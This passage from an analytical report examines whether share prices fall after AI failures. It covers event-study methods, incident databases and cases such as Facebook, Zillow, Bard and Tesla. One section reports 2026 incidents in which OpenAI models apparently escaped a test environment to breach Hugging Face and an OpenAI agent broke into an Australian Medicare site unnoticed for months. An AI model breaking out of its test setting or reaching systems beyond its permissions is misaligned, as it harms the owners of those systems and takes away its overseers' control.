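Asterisks mark results the thesis reports as significant at the 5% level or better. Chinchankar concludes there was no consistent effect, partly because the losses around the Amazon and Google stories reversed the next day. Other news came out on the same days. When the Amazon story broke, for instance, the US Postal Service was proposing a 10% price increase that would have raised Amazon's costs.

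The design makes a real penalty hard to detect. If Amazon alone had lost 1% because of its recruiting tool, the average of the ten companies would have fallen by only 0.1%. The significance test also treats the ten companies as independent, although they are large technology companies whose shares were reacting to the same day's news. If the average correlation between them were 0.3, the two-day test statistic for the Google story would shrink from −2.5 to −1.3.

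This method easily picks up unrelated movements, as one of the thesis's own validation tests shows. In that test, the ten companies have an average two-day gain of 8.4% when Bill Gates left Microsoft's board in March 2020. The pandemic was causing violent swings in share prices at the time, and his departure is not a plausible reason for Tesla and Nvidia to gain value. We therefore can't tell from the thesis whether investors penalise a company for a biased algorithm.

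### Which failures cost the most

Song and colleagues sorted the 120 AI failures they studied into four types. Accuracy failures had the strongest effect on company value, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

This order reflects how much each kind of failure costs shareholders rather than how much harm it does. An inaccurate system may not sell, and an unsafe one can lead to recalls and lawsuits. An unfair system can harm many people without costing its owner much, because rejected job applicants and borrowers often never learn that an algorithm was responsible.

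The exact order is uncertain, however. If each type had 30 failures and the daily standard deviation were 2%, two types would have to differ by about 1 percentage point in their average one-day loss for the difference to be significant. Neighbouring types probably differ by less than that. A single event can also shift the average considerably. Alphabet's share price fell by about 8% after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in a promotional video, and a fall of that size would add almost 0.3 percentage points to the average loss across 30 accuracy failures.

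*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) points to a different ordering, using a different kind of test. It examined whether companies whose shares are sensitive to news about an AI risk earn different returns over time. Of the four kinds of risk news tested, only misinformation had a reliable effect, while privacy and security did not. The two results do not contradict each other, because Shen measured exposure to news that affects many companies at once. The misinformation measure also peaked mostly because of news about AI regulation, so it may have little to do with the cost of an inaccurate product.

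The finding that small companies lose more is easier to believe, because Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found the same pattern after widely covered cyberattacks. We should also expect this pattern because a $50 million lawsuit is 5% of the value of a $1 billion company but 0.0025% of the value of a $2 trillion one.

The stronger reaction in recent years has several possible explanations. Investors may have learned that AI failures are expensive, or AI may now account for more of the profits they expect from these companies. The failures themselves may also have become more serious. Only the first two explanations would mean that investors now react more strongly to the same failure.

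### Risks the company had already disclosed

Share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, according to an article by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) in the business-school magazine *Global Focus*. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in a study of AI incidents and company filings.

One explanation is that the disclosure had already lowered the share price. Suppose a company's annual report raises investors' estimate of the chance of a $10 billion incident from 10% to 40%. The company's value falls by $3 billion when the report comes out and by another $6 billion when the incident happens. Without the disclosure, it would have fallen by $9 billion when the incident happened. The reaction to the incident is a third smaller with the disclosure, but shareholders lose $9 billion in total either way.

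Some evidence suggests that these disclosures are informative. Cao, Liu and colleagues analysed what companies say about AI in their annual reports and found that disclosing AI risk predicts higher tail risk, meaning a greater chance of extreme losses. This explanation would also fit the breach study in which companies with strong privacy policies lost more than others, since a reassuring policy raises investors' expectations and a warning lowers them.

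Disclosure could also reduce the cost of an incident. American companies face legal liability for misleading investors about material risks, and a company that gave a clear warning is harder to sue. If this is the main reason for the smaller reaction, disclosure gives companies less incentive to do safety work, because adding a paragraph to the annual report costs far less than fixing the system.

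Companies that disclose a risk may also differ from those that don't. Allmendinger and colleagues found that eight companies, including large ones such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 87% of the incidents whose type of risk appeared in the company's filings. Since large companies lose a smaller percentage after any failure, disclosure could appear to soften the reaction even if it had no effect. A convincing test would have to compare companies of similar size, or incidents at the same company before and after it began disclosing the risk.

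The smaller reaction may not last. The share of S&P 500 companies that report AI-related risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to The Conference Board (2025), a business research group. When nearly every company gives the same warning, investors learn little from it about any one of them. If the reaction is smaller because of what investors learn from these warnings, the effect should fade as the warnings become routine.

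### How failures get into the samples

Public incident databases are the obvious source of failures for researchers to study, but they depend on the press. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, builds its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles, and this monitor supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in language-model applications, also includes only publicly reported cases and warns that this probably influences its results.

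Relying on press reports to find AI failures can exaggerate the average loss, because a falling share price gives journalists a reason to write about a failure. If a chatbot's mistake cuts a company's value by billions, newspapers report it and databases then record it, but both may miss a similar mistake that didn't move the share price.

Because some failures never become public, the average loss after a reported failure overstates the penalty a company should expect when it decides how much to spend on prevention. If one failure in ten becomes public and the public ones cost 0.5% of the company's value, the expected penalty per failure is 0.05%. A company could reduce that penalty by preventing failures or by hiding them, and event studies can't measure how often companies succeed in hiding them.

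The databases also contain many incidents that an event study can't use. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Allmendinger and colleagues also removed incidents that lacked suitable filings, which left 1,901. After these removals, the proportion of incidents involving malicious use of AI fell from 43% to 8%, largely because the records often do not name the company whose system the attackers used. The proportion involving failures of the AI system itself rose from 13% to 30%. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company that files with the regulator except Alphabet, but it has no publicly traded shares to study.

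Five companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the remaining incidents. They average about 290 incidents each over almost eleven years, or one every nine or ten trading days. An 11-day event window will therefore often contain another incident at the same company. A one-year estimation window, which is meant to capture ordinary trading, would also include about 27 incidents. If each one lowers the share price a little, the market model's estimate of the share's normal drift will include part of that loss, and the model will underestimate the reaction to the next incident.

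The effect of a typical failure on the share price is also hardest to detect at these companies. Even if researchers could treat all 1,901 incidents as independent events, the average one-day loss would have to reach 0.09% to be statistically significant. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $1.8 billion. The average would mostly reflect five very large companies, so it could be close to zero even if smaller companies had large losses.

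Dates are harder to correct because an event study needs the day investors learned of a failure, while databases often record when the harm began or when an editor added the case. Allmendinger and colleagues dated 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents by the start of the harm and the other 865 by the date in the database. Either date is reasonable for their purpose of comparing incidents with annual reports, but neither is suitable for a three-day event window. For example, Amazon's recruiting tool was already biased in 2014 or 2015, and the press reported the bias in October 2018. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that some cases the AI Incident Database added between August and October 2025 had surfaced late or entered the database well after the first reports.

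A wrong date usually makes the estimated loss too small, because the event window then contains ordinary trading instead of the reaction. Suppose the true one-day loss is 1% and a researcher has the right day for only 30 of 120 failures. The expected average is 0.25%, below the 0.36% threshold for statistical significance, so the study would probably miss the reaction. Widening the window to 11 days would capture more of the reactions, but the threshold would rise to about 1.2%. Finding the first public report of each failure by hand is a better solution.

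## What happened in the best-known cases, and did the losses last?

For a single well-known case, a researcher can find the day the news broke and check what else happened that day. The table covers seven events at five companies. "Market" means the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and "relative return" means the share's return minus the index's. The six-month figures start from the last closing price before the news.

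| Event | Date | Share, one day | Market, one day | Relative return | Share, six months | Market, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: Cambridge Analytica | 19 March 2018 | −6.8% | −1.4% | −5.4% | −12% | +6% |
| Facebook: $5 billion privacy fine | 12 July 2019 | +1.8% | +0.5% | +1.3% | +8% | +9% |
| Zillow: end of algorithmic home-buying | 3 November 2021 | −22% (afternoon) | +0.6% | −23% | about −50% | −10% |
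| Alphabet: Bard's error | 8 February 2023 | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6% | +22% | +8% |
| Tesla: recall of 363,000 cars | 16 February 2023 | −5.7% | −1.4% | −4.3% | +5% | +6% |
| General Motors: Cruise loses its permits | 24 October 2023 | −2.3% | +0.7% | −3.0% | about +50% | +20% |
| Tesla: recall of 2 million cars | 13 December 2023 | +1.0% | +1.4% | −0.4% | −23% | +17% |

Of the one-day falls, only Facebook's in 2018, Zillow's and Alphabet's are clearly larger than ordinary noise. If a share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the margin of error for one day is about ±3 percentage points. Tesla's shares are about twice that volatile, so a relative fall of 4.3% is not unusual for them.

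### Facebook's scandal and its fine

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook users without their permission. This was a failure of data protection rather than of an AI system, although the firm used the data to develop ways of predicting how people would vote. The story broke over a weekend, and on Monday Facebook's shares closed at $172.56, reducing the company's market value by $36.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Facebook Loses $36.7B In Market Value Amid Steep Data Scandal Sell-Off*. The S&P 500 fell 1.4% that day (Arkansas Online, *Market report*), so about $29 billion of the loss was specific to Facebook.

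Subtracting the index's return probably removes a little too much of Facebook's loss, because Facebook was a large part of the S&P 500 and the same news hurt similar companies. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that investors wondered whether both Facebook and Alphabet would face tighter regulation, and Alphabet's shares fell too.

The bad news continued for more than a week. Next TV's *Facebook Shares Continue Slide* puts the two-day fall at nearly 10%, though the prices it gives imply a 9.2% fall. On 26 March the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, confirmed that it was investigating. That morning, *Facebook Stock Is in the Red for the Year* (Shen, 2018) reported a further 5% drop while the rest of the market was rising. The shares recovered by the afternoon and closed slightly higher, so an event study based on closing prices would show a much smaller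 reaction than the morning's headlines.

The Associated Press' *Deleting Facebook's billions* (2018) lists what investors had to worry about: users deleting their accounts, advertisers buying less, and governments imposing penalties or new rules. Harm to users could reduce Facebook's profits in any of these ways.

The FTC's penalty came 16 months later. On 12 July 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the commission had approved a settlement of about $5 billion, and Facebook's shares rose 1.8%. The company had told investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the price already reflected most of the cost. A researcher who studied only the July date would wrongly conclude that a record privacy fine cost shareholders nothing. The fine was about a sixth of the $29 billion that Facebook lost on the first day of the scandal.

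### Zillow and Bard

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to estimate the value of homes, which it bought, refurbished and resold. In October 2021 it paused its purchases, and Fortune (2021) reported that some analysts feared it held too many homes. On 2 November its shares closed 11.5% lower at $85.48, according to TipRanks, after press reports that it was trying to sell thousands of houses. That evening it said it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

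The shares had fallen another 22% by the next afternoon, Fox Business reported in *Zillow stock craters on plans to exit house-flipping business*. The two falls total 31%, so the table's one-day figure probably leaves out part of the reaction. That figure also reflects some unrelated news, because Zillow published disappointing quarterly results at the same time.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The property news site Inman (2021) reported that shares in rival home-buying companies barely moved in early trading, which suggests that investors saw the problem as Zillow's own. This evidence is not conclusive, because the benefit to rivals of losing a competitor could have hidden a loss of confidence in the whole industry.

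The second day's fall took roughly $5 billion off Zillow's market value. The company expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million on homes it had yet to buy, about a twentieth of the fall. Most of the fall therefore had another cause, most plausibly that investors no longer expected profits from a growing home-buying business.

Zillow's shareholders bore most of the direct cost of the algorithm's errors, because Zillow overpaid the seller when the algorithm valued a house too highly. The company therefore had a strong financial reason to make its forecasts accurate, which it would not have had if the errors had mainly harmed other people.

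Alphabet's fall in February 2023 also had more to do with the product's prospects than with any harm. In a promotional video, Google's new chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about which telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) attributes the fall to this mistake. According to TechCentral, the shares dropped by as much as 9% during the day, on nearly three times their usual trading volume, and closed 7.7% down. *Alphabet loses over $100 billion after Google's ChatGPT rival Bard makes mistake* (Geronimo, 2023) gives the same closing figure. Subtracting the market's fall leaves a loss closer to $86 billion.

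A wrong fact about a telescope doesn't injure anyone or lead to a fine. TechCentral reports that a Google event on the same day failed to impress, adding to worries that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. According to The Week's *Google's Bard*, investors were disappointed that Google gave so little detail about how it would compete. The article also reports that Microsoft's shares rose 3%, but that was during the day, and they closed slightly lower.

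Investors may have treated the error as a sign that Google was behind, or reacted to the event itself. The two explanations can't be separated using the price, because both pieces of news arrived within hours. The distinction matters for safety because a company that loses value over an inaccurate chatbot has a reason to test it longer, while one that loses value for being late has a reason to release it sooner.

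### Cruise and Tesla

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors' shares fell 2.3%.

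It is hard to isolate the market's reaction to the suspension on this date because General Motors published its quarterly results the same morning and withdrew its profit forecast over a strike, which the car workers' union then extended to one of the company's most profitable factories. Investors also had a reason not to mind the suspension much, since Cruise lost about $700 million that quarter. Stopping its cars delayed a possible future business but was also likely to save money. The case is therefore poor evidence about how investors respond to injuries, although it is serious evidence about Cruise's safety.

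Both Tesla recalls concerned driver-assistance software. The first came in February 2023, when the US road-safety regulator said that cars using the Full Self-Driving beta could behave dangerously at junctions. The second came in December, because Tesla's Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and covered more than five times as many cars. The shares fell 5.7% after the February recall and rose 1.0% after the December one.

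Most of this difference comes from the market. Tesla's shares tend to move about twice as far as the index, so a market model with a slope of 2 predicts a fall of 2.8% on the first date and a rise of 2.7% on the second. The abnormal returns are then −2.9% and −1.8%, both within the margin of error. A small reaction would make sense, because Tesla fixed both faults with software updates sent over the internet, which cost it little whether or not the faults had endangered anyone.

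### Did the prices recover?

Facebook's shares were back above their pre-scandal price by 10 May 2018, less than eight weeks after the story broke. On 26 July they fell 19% in a day, after the company warned of slower revenue growth and rising costs. It attributed the slower growth partly to giving users more privacy choices, and the rising costs partly to higher spending on safety and security. Part of the July fall may therefore have been a delayed effect of the scandal. A study would show a full recovery if it ended in May, but a loss of 18 percentage points relative to the market if it ended in September.

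Alphabet's shares recovered in about two months, and six months after the error they had gained 22%, well ahead of the market. General Motors' shares had risen by about half after six months, helped by a $10 billion buyback that the company announced in November 2023, when it also said it would spend less on Cruise.

Zillow's shares kept falling, but so did those of other companies in its industry. As interest rates rose over the same six months, Opendoor, a rival that kept buying homes, lost about two thirds of its value. Zillow's later decline is therefore poor evidence that its algorithm's failure had a lasting effect on its share price. Tesla's decline after its December recall is also poor evidence of a lasting effect, because its car sales fell in early 2024.

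The six-month differences are too imprecise to show whether any of the losses lasted. With a daily standard deviation of 2%, the margin of error after 125 trading days is about ±44 percentage points. Even Zillow's gap of about 40 points is within that range, and its shares were more volatile than 2% a day, so its margin of error was wider still.

### Why famous cases cannot give an average

The seven relative returns in the table average −5.9%. The 95% interval is wide because there are so few cases, running from −13% to +1%. Without Zillow, the average is −3.1%.

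Selection by the press already distorts incident databases, and it is a larger problem for famous cases. If 1,000 AI failures had no effect on share prices, and daily returns followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, the seven companies with the worst returns would still have lost an average of about 5.5% by chance. A writer who collected only those seven cases would wrongly report a large market penalty.

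The table includes two days on which the share price rose, so it is not just a list of the worst falls. But the cases are not a random sample, and a different selection could give almost any average. Pooled samples with a fixed rule for including failures, such as the 120 cases Song and colleagues studied, have their own problems but are a better basis for an average. Single cases are more useful for finding out why a price moved.

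### OpenAI's agents in 2026

OpenAI's models caused a series of security incidents in 2026, several of which became known while the company was still privately held. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its unreleased models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported that the models escaped the test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

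On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent reached non-public files and could write files to an internal server. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Neither the company nor the government had found evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

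The obvious listed proxies are SoftBank, which owns about 13% of OpenAI according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026), and Microsoft. On 24 September, the first Tokyo trading day after the Medicare disclosure, SoftBank's shares were up by more than 7% at one point, wallstreetONLINE's *SoftBank-Aktie schießt nach oben* (2026) reported. This does not show that investors ignored the breach, for two reasons:

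- SoftBank announced a record bond issue that day, partly to finance a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*.
- The Tokyo exchange had been closed for public holidays from 21 to 23 September. The day's return therefore also reflected three days of foreign news, during which the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.6%.

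Microsoft's dates are no easier to interpret. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.76% as Nasdaq Leads Broad Market Decline* (2026) links the fall in American shares on 23 September to higher interest rates. The next day the S&P 500 was almost unchanged, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/24/2026* (2026). The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026) reports that Microsoft gained 3.7% on 25 September after presenting new features for its Copilot assistant. A three-day window centred on 24 September would include that gain, which could easily hide a small loss from the Medicare news.

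SoftBank's other price movements show only roughly how far its shares could have fallen after OpenAI's Hugging Face admission on 21 July. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a fall of as much as 13% on 14 September as the steepest since 17 July. The shares therefore had no larger fall after the admission, or after OpenAI published its technical review of the breach in August, but they could still have lost 2% or even 5%.

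The fall on 14 September had a different cause. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development over the preceding weekend. SoftBank was down 11.2% in Tokyo when the Nikkei 225 was down 0.8%, according to ABC News' *Asian shares mixed, SoftBank shares plunge after calls to slow AI industry* (2026). Dan Baker, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, thought the fall probably reflected the chance that regulators would slow AI development, and said investors might also fear that more cases of models escaping control would slow it. If he is right, incidents matter to investors mainly because they could delay the industry's growth.

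That day, too, investors had several pieces of news to react to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that the company would not go public in 2026, and Bloomberg reported SoftBank's new $11.87 billion loan the same day. SoftBank's shares had gained 22% in the previous week, according to *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026), so some investors may have been taking profits.

SoftBank's volatility limits what any such test could find. Its shares fell by as much as 16.6% on 20 November and by 15% on 25 November, both times during a wider sell-off of AI shares (Morningstar, *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year*, 2026; EconoTimes). If an incident reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, and its OpenAI stake made up half of SoftBank's value, SoftBank's shares should fall by 1%. If their daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 5%, a researcher would need about 200 separate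 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

A very small reaction to the Medicare breach would also be reasonable. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, which give few people grounds to sue. The incident was alarming mainly because an AI system broke into a government computer and the system's developer did not notice for about two months. Investors would lose money from that only if it led to regulation, lost customers or a more expensive failure later.

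### Character.AI

Character.AI, which had no publicly traded shares, suffered the heaviest financial loss in any of these cases. It ran a service on which people talked to AI companions, and several families sued it over the deaths of users who were minors. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is about 97% below a valuation of $1 billion.

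The lawsuits probably do not explain the whole decline. In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, in a deal that press reports valued at about $2.7 billion. The company lost its leading researchers. Much of the money went to buying out existing investors two months before the first family sued over a child's death, so those investors were largely protected from the claims that followed.

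Even so, liability put pressure on Character.AI that an event study cannot measure, because the company's shares are not publicly traded. In November 2025, with several lawsuits pending, it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, although teenagers were part of its audience. The families also sued Google, but even a $1 billion judgment would be too small to show up in Alphabet's share price.

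## Do investors price AI risk before anything goes wrong?

Investors may price AI risk into some companies' stocks before anything goes wrong, but the evidence is weaker than the headline results suggest. Most of it also concerns data privacy and regulation rather than unsafe AI systems.

When investors expect a failure, it has little effect on the share price because the price already reflects most of the loss. Investors may therefore penalize a careless company before anything goes wrong, by paying less for its shares or requiring a higher return.

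Investors subtract expected losses from their profit forecasts for any company, but in standard theory they demand extra return, called a risk premium, only for risks they cannot reduce by holding many companies' shares. If an investor splits a portfolio equally among 500 companies and an AI failure cuts one company's share price by 20%, the portfolio loses 0.04%. Harm confined to one company should therefore carry no premium, as Yanhui Shen explains in her study of AI risk and share returns. A premium requires a risk that affects many companies at once, such as a new law or a general loss of trust in AI.

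### A model of rare, large losses

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, model companies that use AI to raise their profits but thereby expose themselves to rare, large losses. Examples include data breaches, lawsuits over discrimination and claims for faulty products. In simplified notation, a company's value is

V = (π − p × L) ÷ (r + λ)

Here π is the yearly profit without an accident, p is the yearly chance of an accident, and L is the average loss from one. r is the ordinary required return, and λ is the premium investors demand for tail risk.

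The chance of an accident rises with the company's use of AI and with the square of its weakness in managing social risks. Better management therefore reduces risk most at the companies that manage it worst. If management is scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), moving from 0 to 0.2 removes 36% of the AI-related accident risk that a company at 0 faces, while moving from 0.8 to 1 removes only 4%. Badly managed companies also lose more in each accident, which raises λ further.

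For example, a company with profits of $10 billion a year and a required return of 5% is worth $200 billion. If AI exposes it to a 2% yearly chance of losing $20 billion, its expected loss is $0.4 billion a year and its value falls to $192 billion. If investors also demand an extra 0.25 percentage points of return, its value falls to about $183 billion. Shareholders would have lost about $17 billion before any accident, and better risk management could recover part of it.

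The model assumes that investors demand a premium even for accidents that affect a single company. That conflicts with the argument about spreading risk, unless accidents tend to affect many companies at once or investors own shares in only a few companies. Even without the premium, the company in the example would lose $8 billion in value.

### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ceccarelli and Wang argue that the release made investors more aware of AI's dangers as well as its benefits, so companies that manage social risks badly should have done worse. They measured management quality with ESG scores that the rating firm MSCI had issued by the end of October. Their sample of about 1,830 American companies excludes technology firms, so it covers businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

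Companies in the lowest fifth of ESG scores had an average CAR of −2.9% from the day before the release to ten trading days after it, compared with about +1.0% for those in the highest fifth. If the companies' abnormal returns were independent, each average would have a margin of error of about ±1 percentage point, but an average correlation of just 0.01 between them would widen that to ±2.2 points.

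Ceccarelli and Wang then compared companies in the same industry, controlling for size, debt, profitability, market sensitivity and other characteristics. Companies in the lowest fifth still did 2.3 points worse than those in the middle fifth (t = −2.5). The other fifths did not differ significantly from the middle one, which fits the model's prediction that the worst-managed companies suffer most.

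The pattern was also stronger at companies with more exposure to AI. A company counted as highly exposed if it was above the median on three measures: growth in its share of AI-skilled workers, how much of its staff's work generative AI could do, and its stock of data. About 17% of companies qualified. Among them, those with the lowest ESG scores did about 5 points worse than the rest. The gap was 0.5 points and not significant among less exposed companies.

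Of the three parts of the ESG score, only the social part predicted returns, and the clearest link was with privacy and data security. Companies whose privacy score was one standard deviation lower had CARs 2.2 points lower (t = 4.6). The paper lists results for 15 detailed scores, but a t-statistic that large is unlikely to arise by chance in 15 tests. However, MSCI's privacy score combines how much risk a company's business involves with how well the company manages it, and the management part alone has a t-statistic of only 2.3. Some of the effect may therefore reflect a company's line of business, which better precautions would not change.

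The scores do predict future failures to some extent. A company with an ESG score one point higher on a ten-point scale was 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in 2023–24.

### Can one date support the result?

All the companies in the main test share one event date, so anything else that hurt low-ESG companies in those two weeks would produce the same pattern. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said that interest-rate rises could soon slow, and the S&P 500 gained 3.1%. The window also includes an inflation report on 13 December and an interest-rate rise on 14 December.

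The gap took time to appear, which makes other news harder to rule out:

| Event window | Difference in CAR per ESG point | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| [−1,+1] | 0.23 points | 1.2 |
| [−1,+3] | 0.38 points | 1.7 |
| [−1,+5] | 0.52 points | 2.1 |
| [−1,+10] | 0.80 points | 2.8 |
| [−1,+15] | 0.75 points | 2.7 |

A slow reaction is plausible because few investors understood ChatGPT's importance on the first day. But a researcher using the usual three-day window would have found nothing significant.

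Ceccarelli and Wang's controls deal with part of the problem. Controlling for debt, for instance, should remove some of the effect of interest-rate news. Their test that allows for companies' returns moving together gave a p-value of about 0.01. This is good evidence that the pattern was unusual, but it can't show that ChatGPT caused it. The result also depends on the rating firm. Scores from S&P Global gave a similar result, but unadjusted scores from a third firm, Sustainalytics, gave an insignificant one (t = −1.1).

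### Lower expected profits or a higher required return?

Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors raised the return they required from low-ESG companies. They first checked whether analysts had cut their profit forecasts for those companies over the following three months, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that expected profits hadn't fallen, because analysts usually forecast a normal year and leave out a small chance of a large accident.

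Put options pay out when a share falls below a set price, so they work as insurance. Between November and December 2022, insurance against a crash became more expensive relative to insurance against a moderate fall. The change was larger at low-ESG companies, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level (t = −1.8). A broader measure of how far option prices are skewed towards large losses gave a somewhat stronger result (t = 2.3).

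Neither option result was reliably stronger at companies with high AI exposure. Ceccarelli and Wang attribute this partly to a smaller sample and noisier data. Still, the option prices show only that investors became more worried about low-ESG companies, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

If investors had begun to demand a premium, low-ESG companies should have earned higher returns afterwards. The researchers tested a portfolio that bought the AI-exposed companies with the lowest ESG scores and bet against those with the highest. It gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024. The same strategy among less exposed companies gained about 16%, which was not significant after adjusting for standard risk factors.

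The 55% gain comes to about 20% a year after the same adjustment, which is far too large to be the premium. If investors had suddenly demanded an extra 20% a year for two years, these companies' share prices would first have had to fall by about 30%. They fell by only about 5 points relative to other AI-exposed companies. For a company with constant profits and a 5% required return, a fall of that size implies a permanent premium of less than 0.3 points a year. Most of the portfolio's gain must have come from something else, such as luck or better profits than investors had expected. Its t-statistics are between 2.1 and 2.3, and Ceccarelli and Wang do not claim to have established a new priced risk.

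### Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days. Ceccarelli and Wang used the dismissal as a second test because press reports linked it to disagreements over safety and the speed of development, and because it revealed nothing about what AI could do.

From the day before the dismissal to two trading days after it, companies with ESG scores one standard deviation higher had CARs about 0.5 points higher (t = 2.4). Companies in the lowest fifth by ESG score had CARs 0.8 points lower than those in the middle, a difference significant only at the 10% level. As before, the link with ESG scores was stronger at companies with high AI exposure (t = 2.3 for the difference).

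A second date with the same pattern makes coincidence less likely, and the short window leaves less room for other news. But it is unclear what investors learned from the dismissal. The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid, and a law firm's review later concluded that product safety concerns were not the reason. Investors may have worried about AI safety that week, or about whether a major supplier of AI would survive. Checking whether the gap closed after Altman returned could help tell these apart, since fears about safety should have faded differently from fears about supply.

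Neither test measures a penalty on OpenAI or any other developer. If Ceccarelli and Wang are right, a retailer or bank that uses AI has a financial reason to protect its customers' data. That does not give an AI lab a reason to make its models safer unless those customers demand it.

### News about AI risk and regulation

Yanhui Shen's study covers ten years instead of one or two dates. She collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mention both AI and risk. A statistical model sorted their vocabulary into 18 topics, and she kept the 14 in which at least a quarter of the sampled articles discussed a real AI harm. She then matched these topics to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI.

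Only four categories matched well enough to produce a daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. AI system safety, the category closest to alignment work, received no weight, so the study provides no evidence on whether investors demand a premium for unsafe AI systems. Shen thought such a premium unlikely at this stage because most technical failures still affect individual systems and their users.

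Each month, Shen estimated how strongly every share had responded to unexpected changes in each kind of news, then compared the following month's returns. Shares that tended to rise with misinformation news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that tended to fall with it, after adjusting for standard risk factors. The unadjusted difference of 0.43% was not significant (t = 1.5). Shen also ran 30 versions of a second test that estimated all four premiums together, and only the misinformation premium was significant in any of them. It was significant in all 30.

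Shares that rise on misinformation news earn more, and Shen's explanation is that the measure tracks how clear AI policy is. It rests on a single topic, covering elections, regulation and online platforms, and it peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. On this reading, the shares do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they become less certain, so investors want compensation for holding them. If the news were simply bad, the shares would act as insurance and investors would accept lower returns on them. The companies behind these shares also tend to invest more, which makes sense if they have more to lose from unclear rules.

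This explanation is plausible, but Shen developed it after seeing the result. The measure counts articles without recording whether the rules became clearer, and a new bill can create uncertainty as easily as reduce it.

A more serious problem is that the shares' sensitivity to the news hardly lasted. When Shen formed the portfolios, the gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom fifths of shares was 0.092. In the following month, over which she measured returns, it was 0.004. Such a small difference in exposure makes it hard to establish that investors earn a premium for bearing the risk.

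Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, also found signs that investors care about regulation. He measured how much companies and analysts discussed AI on earnings calls, then compared the companies' stock returns from 2009 to 2024. When he weighted companies by size, stocks with the most AI discussion returned about 0.7% to 1.0% a month more than those with the least, after adjusting for standard risk factors. When he weighted companies equally, they returned less than those with the least. He argues that investors demand higher returns from large companies exposed to AI regulation, but are drawn to the opportunities at smaller companies just starting to use AI.

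His event studies fit that account. In the ten trading days after Biden's order of 30 October 2023, the companies that discussed AI most underperformed those that discussed it least by 1.84 percentage points (t = −2.5). The gap shrank when he left out large companies. After ChatGPT's release, the companies that discussed AI most outperformed by 1.49 points (t = 2.7). But a premium of 8% to 12% a year is implausibly large, and the period includes an exceptional boom in large technology shares. When he re-estimated the premium with a method that allows for omitted risks, most results were insignificant.

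If investors do demand higher returns when regulation is uncertain, companies have a financial reason to seek clear or lenient rules. Safer systems would reduce the returns investors demand for this risk only if they made strict or unpredictable regulation less likely.

### Warnings in annual reports

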